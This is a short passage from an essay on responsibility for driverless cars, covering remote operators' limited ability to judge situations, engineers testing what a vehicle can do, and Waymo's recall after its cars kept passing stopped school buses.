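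The same rule applies to the remote operators some companies employ to help cars from a control room. An operator who joins a video link a few seconds before a car overtakes, while looking after several other cars, can't fairly take responsibility for judging a bend she has barely seen. She might reasonably take responsibility for a decision about a stationary car if she has time to look around and the authority to refuse.

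Tracing has to lead mainly to people at the developer, the fleet operator and the regulator. Nobody has to follow every calculation in a neural network, because the condition concerns what the system can do and what effects it may have. An engineer can learn through tests how far away an oncoming car must be before the vehicle will pass a cyclist, and whether it detects a bend when the road has no line. An engineer who has not run such tests is in much the same position as the driver who assumes the car passes only when it is safe.

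Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how slowly a driverless fleet can respond to lawmakers' reasons. A human driver who had forgotten the rule could have corrected herself at the next bus, but Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses even after a software update. By recalling the software, the company took responsibility for repairing the fault. To satisfy the backward link, it would also have to be able to identify the decisions that led its cars to pass the buses.
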